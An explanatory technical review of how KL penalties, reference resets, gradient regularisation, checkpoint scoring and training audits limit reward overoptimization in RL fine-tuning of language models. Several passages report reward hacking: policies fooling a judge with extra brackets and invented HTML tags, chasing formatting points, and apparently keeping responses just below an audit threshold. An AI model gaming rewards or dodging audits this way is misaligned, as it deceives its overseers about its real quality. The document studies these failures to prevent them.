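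## What happened when reasoning runs changed or dropped the KL penalty?

DeepSeek's GRPO training objective included a KL penalty when it was introduced in 2024, but several later teams removed it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) lists GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) and Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) as models whose developers dropped the penalty. Moonshot AI kept it for stability when training Kimi K2. The default runs in *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye et al., 2026) and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) had no penalty, but both papers also report tests with small coefficients.

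| Training run | Reward | KL coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | Rule-based checks | No penalty |
| Kimi K2 | Rule-based checks | Penalty kept |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, mathematics | Correct final answer | 0 (also tested 0.0001 to 0.01) |
| Tang and Munos, mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.001 |
| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.05 to 1 |
| Jin and colleagues, code | The model's own confidence | 0 (also tested 0.005) |
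| Ackermann and colleagues, school mathematics | Answer and format checks, or a judge model | 0 and 0.05 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | Reward model | 0.03 to 0.1 |

The same KL coefficient can restrain two of these runs very differently because they scale rewards differently. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ackermann and colleagues leave out that division, and their rewards in school mathematics go up to 5.

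### Reasons for dropping the penalty

According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work on reasoning has mostly dropped the KL penalty so that the policy can move further from its starting point. ProRL, a 2025 project, kept the penalty, but after enough training the penalty outweighed the reward and limited how far the policy could move.

If the initial policy already solves a problem occasionally, it needs to move only a few nats of KL to solve it every time. But small changes across a long response can still add up to a large KL distance. This is a good argument for a smaller KL coefficient in long reasoning, but a weaker argument for dropping the penalty.

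Another reason to drop the penalty is to save time and memory, since computing it requires running every response through a frozen copy of the initial policy. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose λ = 0 partly to avoid this overhead. The extra time is small because generating responses takes much longer than anything else. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. Memory can matter more, since a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

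Rule-based checkers also seem to remove one of the original reasons for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep responses close to those their reward model was trained on. A program that compares an answer with the known solution isn't trained on any responses, so it can't become less accurate on unfamiliar ones the way a reward model does.

A reward that requires no learned judgement can still reward the wrong thing. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target image. After learning to imitate an expert program's routes, the model succeeded in 50.8% of tasks. They then tried GRPO on single steps, using the expert's next action as the correct answer, but this reduced the success rate. GRPO on whole attempts in the simulator raised success slightly, to 51.4%. Agreeing with the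 expert at one step is only a proxy for reaching the target, and it gives the model little information about how to recover from a wrong turn.

### Checked mathematics

In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method, iGRPO, the model writes several drafts, and the best one becomes part of the prompt for a second attempt. Training then reinforces second attempts that reach a correct final answer. The researchers tested four KL coefficients and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

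| λ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.87% |
| 0.0001 | 70.23% |
| 0.001 | 69.31% |
| 0.01 | 69.91% |

The results show no trend, and the best and worst differ by less than one point. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give no margins of error for the sweep, so the order of the four results could be due to chance.

The coefficients were also small. At λ = 0.0001, a policy 100 nats from the initial policy receives a penalty of only 0.01, which is almost no penalty. Training lasted for one pass over 7,500 problems, so the policy may not have moved far enough for the larger coefficients to matter much either. The penalty also compares the two policies on prompts that contain a draft, while the benchmarks use the original prompts, so it limits movement on the benchmarks only indirectly.

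The sweep supports leaving out the penalty in short runs with a reliable checker. It can't show whether a penalty does anything that early stopping doesn't, because the results include only final accuracy and show no drop that either method could have prevented.

### Rewards from the model's own confidence

Jin and colleagues studied rewards that do lead to a fall. Writing good tests for programs is expensive, so they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for being confident in its own code. They measured confidence in four ways:

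- self-certainty, which is higher the further the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform
- token entropy, which is lower when the model has less doubt about the next token (and earns more reward when it is lower)
- trajectory entropy, which here means the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote
- probability disparity, the gap between the two most likely next tokens

The gold reward was the share of solutions that passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For each confidence reward, the table compares a run without a penalty to one with λ = 0.005.

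| Reward | Best, λ = 0 | End, λ = 0 | Best, λ = 0.005 | End, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |

The penalty made almost no difference to the best accuracy, which averaged 15.5% without it and 15.6% with it, as expected if a penalty only slows the policy down. The evidence is weak, however, because each setting had one run and the benchmark had only 279 problems. Jin and colleagues also plotted accuracy against training steps, so the peaks could lie at different KL distances.

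The final accuracies are harder to compare because the runs had different lengths. The largest apparent benefit, for self-certainty, comes from comparing step 200 without a penalty to step 80 with one. Response length gives a fairer comparison. Responses started at about 7,350 tokens and shrank to about 1,460 by step 80 with the penalty, and to below 1,000 by step 90 without it. The penalty may have slowed this collapse a little, but it didn't prevent it.

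A coefficient of 0.005 is weak for these rewards. Jin and colleagues standardise them, so a response one standard deviation above average gets an advantage of about 1. If the code sums KL over the response, the penalty doesn't cancel that advantage until KL reaches about 200 nats. With real tests as the reward, the same model ended at 15.4% without any penalty and showed no such collapse.

### Resetting the reference model

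The KL penalty normally measures distance from the initial policy throughout training. ProRL instead occasionally replaced the reference model with the current policy, which is called a reference reset. After a reset, the penalty starts again from zero, although the policy is still as far from the initial policy as before.

Suppose training converges between resets. The first stage ends at the tilted policy, π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r/λ). The second stage tilts π₁ by the same factor, which gives π₀ × exp(2r/λ). After k stages the policy is

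π_k ∝ π₀ × exp(k × r/λ)

This is the tilted policy for a coefficient of λ/k. In theory, then, resets are a roundabout way of lowering the coefficient.

Resetting the reference policy also makes the logged KL understate how far the policy has moved from the initial policy. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the penalty coefficient is λ, each stage ends σ²/(2λ²) nats from its own reference. After k stages, the distance from the initial policy is k² times as large. For example, five stages of 4 nats each put the policy 100 nats from where it started, but the logged KL never exceeds 4. To place such a run on a gold–KL curve, developers have to keep the initial policy and measure the distance from it separately.

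Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference policy every 200 steps on the Reddit summarisation task. They tuned the KL coefficient both with and without resets. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
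|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four policies by 8 to 16 points. For the smallest Pythia policy, Ackermann and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL distance from the initial policy, and resets did better than every fixed coefficient they tried. None of the mathematics, code or navigation experiments described above includes such a plot.

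The theory of tilted policies doesn't predict this improvement. Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed reference at λ = 0.06 with resets at λ = 0.3. In theory, the two should be roughly equivalent after five stages. At step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as predicted, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Keeping the original reference and lowering λ in stages also helped, though not as much as resets.

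Their explanation is that training finds a better kind of optimum if it continues after the proxy reward levels off. Early in each stage, reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. Later the gradient shrank, and small random changes to the policy's weights reduced the reward less. The proxy also became better at predicting which of the policy's responses the gold model preferred, so the next stage started where the proxy was more accurate.

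The form of the penalty may also partly explain why resets helped. Ackermann and colleagues used k3 in the loss, which approximates the reversed KL penalty. In the earlier three-type example, resets at λ = 4 raise the best gold reward under the reversed penalty from 0.15 to 0.30 after seven stages, closer to the ordinary penalty's 0.41. The two penalties are nearly the same over short distances, so many short stages follow the ordinary path more closely than one long stage does. This calculation treats each response as a single choice and assumes every stage converges. It suggests resets might help less if the penalty had the correct gradient, which Ackermann and colleagues did not test.

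### Penalising the gradient

Resets need many more training steps, so Ackermann and colleagues also tried to reach the same kind of optimum directly. Their method, gradient regularisation, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

average proxy reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average proxy reward‖²

γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means a small change in the policy's weights would change the reward a lot. To apply the penalty, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update so that the gradient gets smaller. The extra computation increased the time for a policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds in the experiment where generating a batch took 7.4 seconds.

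The argument for the method is that a proxy must be wrong if it gives very different scores to nearly identical responses. Suppose that the proxy's scores for two similar responses differ by more than 3, so that it predicts a preference of at least 95%. If their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, the true preference is no stronger than 62%. Ackermann and colleagues show that the proxy's excess loss is then at least

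2 × (0.95 − 0.62)² × the share of such pairs

or about 0.22 times that share. They also show that flatter optima limit how common such pairs can be.

The proof applies to continuous actions such as a robot's movements, and applying it to text requires some measure of how similar two responses are. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. A small gradient also does not guarantee an accurate proxy, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region in which the proxy is consistently wrong.

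Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and also judged the final responses. They tuned the strength of each method for each model size, but tried only one value of γ for the largest policy. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

| Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularisation |
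|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

This comparison is evidence against the view that a KL penalty only stops training early. The unpenalised runs also stopped early, yet runs with the penalty scored 4 to 9 points higher. Without a penalty, the smallest policy's win rate was 12.8%, the same as before reinforcement learning, so it had no improvement that a different stopping time could have preserved.

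The gap could have other explanations. The KL result is the best of two to five coefficients, while the unpenalised run had no coefficient to choose, so some of the difference could be luck. An unpenalised policy also moves faster and might pass its peak between two evaluations. Without the KL distances, we can't tell whether the penalty gave a higher gold reward at the same distance or just made the peak easier to catch.

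For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, training a new reward model each time. Win rates with the KL penalty were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. Gradient regularisation did better each time, with 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%, but results varied much more between repetitions than between methods. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, reaching 42.4%.

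### The same penalty with a checker and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues then trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, the reward came from a program that checked the final answer. In the others, it came from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The gold reward was accuracy on test problems.

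| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, λ = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checker, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The same KL coefficient reduced accuracy by 8 points for the smaller policy with the checker and raised it by 54 points for the larger policy with the judge. Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Giving a judge the reference answer therefore doesn't make it as reliable as a program that compares answers.

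The 1.9% is the accuracy at the end of a collapsed run. In the plotted run with the smaller policy, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Stopping at the right time would have avoided much of the damage, so these results don't show that the penalty did more than early stopping could have.

The reward in the checker runs also had a weakness, because it gave up to 2 points for a correct answer but up to 3 for formatting. Training without a penalty made the 0.5-billion-parameter policy focus on formatting, and it ended with better formatting but lower accuracy than under gradient regularisation. Both checks worked as intended, but their combined score was a poor measure of mathematical ability.

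The problem was milder when the model was rewarded only for correct answers, with a small bonus for showing steps. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder set of problems, without any KL penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. They call this a form of reward hacking, but the policy may have forgotten how to solve some hard problems as it trained on easier ones. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same period.

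Neither set of mathematics experiments compares gradient regularisation with a well-tuned KL penalty. The MATH experiment had no run with a KL penalty, and the GSM8K runs reused λ = 0.05 from the earlier work on preferences, where responses had at most 106 tokens. GSM8K responses could have up to 768, so the same change per token could lead to a penalty about seven times as large. A smaller coefficient might have removed the KL penalty's disadvantage in the runs with the checker, and a different one might have narrowed the 12-point gap in the runs with the judge.

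## How can a KL coefficient or stopping point be chosen?

A developer who could see gold reward throughout training would keep the checkpoint where it was highest. Gold reward is expensive to measure, so developers either decide beforehand how far the policy should move or pay for enough measurements to find the peak. They can't use the fitted curves to locate the peak on a new task, but the curves do show which errors in λ reduce gold reward the most.

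### From a coefficient to a KL distance

The KL coefficient λ effectively sets a limit on KL distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a suitable λ, the penalised objective has the same solution as maximising proxy reward within a fixed KL budget. With a smaller budget, the policy still optimises the same flawed proxy but stays closer to the initial policy.

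The calculation that follows combines this idea with the 2022 curve and does not come from either paper. Suppose the highest proxy gain available at a KL distance K is c√K, where c is a constant. Training then maximises c√K − λK. At the optimum, the last nat adds exactly λ to the proxy reward:

c/(2√K) = λ, so K = c²/(4λ²)

Halving λ therefore quadruples the KL distance and doubles its square root, d. If λ* is the coefficient that makes the policy settle at the gold peak, a run with coefficient λ settles at a d that is u times the peak's d, where u = λ*/λ. By the reinforcement learning formula, its gold gain is u(1 − log u) times the peak gain.

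| λ, relative to the best value | KL, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 9 | −30% |
| Half | 4 | 61% |
| Equal | 1 | 100% |
| Twice | 0.25 | 85% |
| Three times | 0.11 | 70% |

Setting the KL coefficient λ to half its best value loses about 39% of the peak gain, while setting it to twice its best value loses about 15%. A larger λ is therefore safer when the best value is uncertain. For example, if the best value is equally likely to be half or twice a developer's guess, using the guess keeps 73% of the peak gain on average, and using 1.5 times the guess keeps 82%.

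This assumes that training converges, that proxy reward grows like √KL, and that gold reward follows the 2022 formula. All three hold only approximately. Runs with a small λ take longer to converge and may end before they do. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward grew roughly linearly in √KL, but only after an early bend. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, halving λ multiplied KL by five instead of the predicted four, which would raise the two losses to 56% and 19%. If gold reward never falls, as can happen with an accurate checker, a larger λ has no such advantage and only limits the policy's improvement.

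Human ratings of InstructGPT are loosely consistent with this pattern. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. If the true optimum lay midway between 0.01 and 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, each would achieve at least 92% of the peak gain, so raters would struggle to tell them apart.

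The formula can also give a starting value for λ from a target KL. Suppose proxy reward rises by 0.8 per unit of d in a short run without a penalty, and the target is 10 nats. Then λ = 0.8/(2√10), or about 0.13. The penalised run may settle at a somewhat higher KL than the target, because Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raises proxy reward at a given KL, which means a larger c. Under the same assumptions, the total proxy gain of a settled run is 2λ times its KL distance. A much larger gain suggests that the run has not settled yet.

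### Holding KL at a target

Even with everything else fixed, λ doesn't determine where a run ends. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances. To make runs comparable, they introduced a controller that adjusts λ during training:

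error = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new λ = λ × (1 + 0.1 × error)

λ rises when the policy is too far from the initial policy, which pulls it back, and falls when the policy is too close. Each update changes λ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. One experiment used a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations of a text, with a sentiment classifier as the reward.

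With a controller, the developer doesn't have to work out how λ translates into KL for a particular reward scale, but still has to choose the target, and training can still go wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive controller that started at λ = 0.05. Partway through, the training reward began to drop because the policy had moved so far that the KL penalty dominated the reward. This was not overoptimization, since the reward that fell was the one being optimized. Slow adjustment can make such a drop worse, because λ keeps rising until KL is back below the target, even if the policy is already moving back toward the initial policy.

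A target or coefficient that works for one pair of models may not work for another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model earned a reward at each token based on how much more probable a teacher made that token than a reference model did. The best fixed coefficient differed between teacher–student pairs, and a larger reward did not imply better validation results. An adaptive penalty kept the average token reward near zero after an initial correction, so the student didn't simply maximise it. Copying a coefficient from a published recipe is therefore a weak substitute for measuring quality on the task.

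### Scoring saved checkpoints

The most direct way to find the peak is to save checkpoints and have people, or a stronger judge model not used in training, score them. A few checkpoints are enough if they are spaced by KL instead of training steps. If each checkpoint is at twice the KL distance of the one before, some checkpoint is always within a factor of √2 of the peak KL. By the 2022 formula, that checkpoint keeps at least 98% of the peak gain. Seven checkpoints cover the range from 2.5 to 160 nats.

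Noise in the scores is a bigger problem than the gaps between checkpoints. Suppose all seven checkpoints are equally good and each gets 500 human comparisons, which gives its score a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest score will overstate that checkpoint's quality by about 3 points on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

Repeatedly consulting the same benchmark causes a similar bias. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, lists what developers should decide before selecting checkpoints: the validation objectives, how often to evaluate, how long to wait for an improvement, the tolerances, and the rule for keeping checkpoints. If they select on the final benchmark instead, they can't tell learning from adaptation to the test.

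This method also fails if the judge has the same weaknesses as the training reward. Human raters reduce that risk, but they can miss errors that take expertise or time to find.

A plateau in proxy reward is easy to observe, but it is an unreliable signal for when to stop training. It often comes too late, because proxy reward keeps rising well past the gold peak. It can also come too early. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues that periodically reset the reference model, waiting longer before each reset gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, and the gradient kept shrinking even after proxy reward had levelled off.

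Continuing to train from the peak with a KL penalty may not improve the model further. *ARMOR* (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The experimenters saved the checkpoint just before validation accuracy fell, then resumed from it with several KL coefficients (λ). They concluded that the usual penalty was not enough to keep training stable and the model improving. They explain that the penalty discourages solutions the reference model rarely writes, but does not discourage the loss of valid solutions. At λ = 1, it resisted every change alike. This is a reason to keep the peak checkpoint rather than rely on a penalty to make further training work.

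### Estimating the curve before training

Developers can also estimate part of the gold curve without training a policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gold gain of the tilted policy is

covariance of gold reward and exp(proxy reward/λ)/Z, over responses drawn from π₀

To use this, sample n responses to a prompt from the initial policy and score each with both the proxy and a gold judge. Give response i a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(proxy reward/λ), with the weights summing to one. Then

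gold gain ≈ weighted average of gold reward − ordinary average of gold reward

KL ≈ sum over responses of wᵢ × log(n × wᵢ)

λ affects only the weights, so one set of scores gives estimates for every λ. Ziegler and colleagues had already used sampling to estimate the highest proxy reward achievable at each KL distance in their sentiment task. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimated gain in the training reward typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though it took more samples when λ was small.

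Small λ is a problem because the exponential puts nearly all the weight on a few high-scoring responses. The KL estimate can't exceed log n, the value it reaches when one response gets all the weight. This limit is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 9.2 for 10,000, but the estimate becomes unreliable well below it. If proxy reward is normally distributed, n weighted responses are equivalent to only about n × exp(−2 × KL) equally weighted ones. At 3 nats, 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 25.

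Rare exploits cause a more serious error. In the earlier three-type example, where one response in a thousand is an exploit, a batch of 1,000 responses contains no exploits 37% of the time. The gold curve estimated from such a batch rises towards 1 and never falls. Averaging over many prompts reduces ordinary noise but can't reveal an exploit that appears in none of the batches.

The estimate also describes an ideal policy, but PPO and GRPO ended up far from the ideal curve in the same paper. The estimate is therefore more useful for rejecting a proxy than for approving one. If gold reward starts to fall within the first 2 or 3 nats, the developer needs a better proxy or a large λ. If it keeps rising, the peak could still be just beyond the range the samples cover.

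### Rules that need no gold scores during training

According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This suggests how to adjust a budget that already works, but not how to find one. After a tenfold increase in comparisons, a developer would add log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

For a policy that peaked at 10 nats, that means lowering λ by only about 10%. Because the curve is flat near its peak, leaving λ unchanged would lose less than 1% of the new peak gain. The rule matters little unless the dataset grows enormously or the original budget was small. It is untested with human preferences and in reinforcement learning, where the adjustment might have to be larger.

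Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that guarantees true reward won't fall, given a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a vector of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward is a vector of the same length. They measure the disagreement between two rewards by the angle between them, after removing the parts of each that can't affect how it ranks policies.

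Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and training moves the occupancy measure in a direction at an angle φ from the proxy. The true reward could then be at an angle of φ + θ from that direction. It is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

Here cos φ is the rate at which proxy reward rises per unit of distance, divided by the steepest possible rate. The rule stops training when this fraction falls below sin θ. If θ is 30°, that happens when proxy reward rises at less than half the steepest possible rate.

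Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves towards a goal. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it. But early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall.

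The guarantee depends on θ. If θ is too large, training stops too early. If θ is smaller than the real angle, the worst-case result can be as bad as that of unrestricted optimization. The rule also picks the best stopping point only if proxy gains per unit of distance shrink during training. Otherwise, it may stop at a worse point, but true reward still won't fall.

Applying the rule to a language model is harder. Nobody can list the model's full occupancy measure, and Karwowski and colleagues note that estimates from sampled behaviour may be noisy and require a lot of resources. The angle also ignores how rare a response is. In the three-type example, the proxy is closely correlated with gold reward on the initial policy's responses, but the angle between the two rewards is 131° if we treat each type as a single response. No movement is guaranteed to help when θ is above 90°, so even a developer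 who knew the true angle couldn't use the rule to justify any training, although light optimization raises gold reward in this example.

### Audits during training

Another option is to audit a small share of responses during training by obtaining their gold scores. Wang and colleagues tested this with their Qwen policy and Qwen proxy. An audited response received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward. If the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance, the response also received a penalty proportional to the excess. Unaudited responses received the proxy reward.

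The experiments varied the probability of an audit and the size of the fine, keeping their product constant in the main comparison. Targeted audits checked responses that the main proxy scored much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. Because training now used the gold reward, two judge models from an unrelated family evaluated the policies. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred the trained policy's response to the initial policy's.

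| Audits | Fine multiplier | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% of responses | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted, 5% planned | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, since a few heavily fined responses could dominate an update. The rare audits halved the share of proxy gain that had no matching gold gain, from 0.41 to 0.20, but barely changed the win rate, so a gold reward used in training can't also serve as the final test.

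Targeted audits had the highest win rate but were no more efficient per audit than random ones. As the policy changed, the two proxies disagreed more often, and targeted audits checked 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%. Weak evidence also suggested that the policy had learned to keep responses just below the audit threshold. Random audits check a fixed share of responses and have no threshold to avoid.

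Auditing 5% of responses still requires about 15,000 gold scores during training, because each run generated about 307,000 responses. This is practical with a strong judge model but much harder with human raters. The experiments also used a single policy–proxy pair and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

Audits can also help developers choose a stopping point if they record the gold scores without training on them. At 512 responses per step, auditing 5% gives about 1,300 scores every 50 steps. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so a developer could notice a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations.

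### A worked test for a judge reward

Suppose a team trains a model to reason about medical questions, and a small judge model scores its final answers. The team wants to choose λ and find out whether the penalty helps at all. The numbers in this example are invented, but the design addresses the problems described above.

The team measures proxy reward in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores and starts with a short run without a penalty, in which proxy reward rises by 0.6 per unit of d. With c = 0.6 in the formula K = c²/(4λ²), runs with coefficients of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.015 should settle at about 25, 100 and 400 nats. The team then does twelve runs, using three random seeds for each of these coefficients and for λ = 0. All runs put the penalty in the reward and skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so λ keeps the same meaning throughout.

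The team measures KL from the initial policy, summed over the whole response, on a fixed set of prompts. It saves a checkpoint whenever a run first passes 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 nats. The most strongly penalised runs may reach only the first three distances. These runs should continue after KL levels off, with a checkpoint at the end, because rare exploits can keep becoming more common while KL hardly changes.

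A judge from another model family then scores every checkpoint. The team doesn't give it the training judge's rubric or reasoning, and never trains on its scores. The team uses half the evaluation prompts to choose the best KL distance for training without a penalty, and the best combination of λ and KL distance for training with a penalty. It uses the other half to compare the two choices. Finally, people compare the two policies' answers on 1,000 new prompts without knowing which policy wrote which. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% would be clearly distinguishable from 50%.

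Comparing policies at the same KL distance isn't enough to decide whether the penalty beats early stopping. A penalty might remove useless changes, so that the policy reaches the same peak gold reward at a smaller distance. That would improve the gold–KL frontier, but a developer could get an equally good policy by stopping an unpenalised run at its peak.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Gold curves overlap at every shared distance | The penalty acts like early stopping |
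| Penalised runs are better at the same KL, but the peaks are equally high | The penalty saves KL without producing a better policy |
| The best penalised policy beats the best unpenalised one, and people agree | The penalty does more than stop training early |
| The held-out judge prefers the penalised policy, but people don't | The penalised policy may be exploiting the judge |
| Penalised runs are worse at the same KL | The penalty makes the path worse, perhaps by giving exploits time to spread |

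A higher proxy reward at the same KL would not be evidence that the penalty helps, because the gold curve may not improve. A higher gold reward at the final step would not be evidence either, because the unpenalised run might have continued past its peak gold reward.

The design also favours the penalty, because the team picks the best of three coefficients and compares it with only one unpenalised setting. New prompts correct for noise in the scores but not for a lucky training run. If the penalty appears to do better, the team should repeat both chosen settings with new seeds before relying on the result. If the curves overlap, it can drop the penalty and keep the best saved checkpoint, or use a λ that makes the policy settle slightly before the peak.
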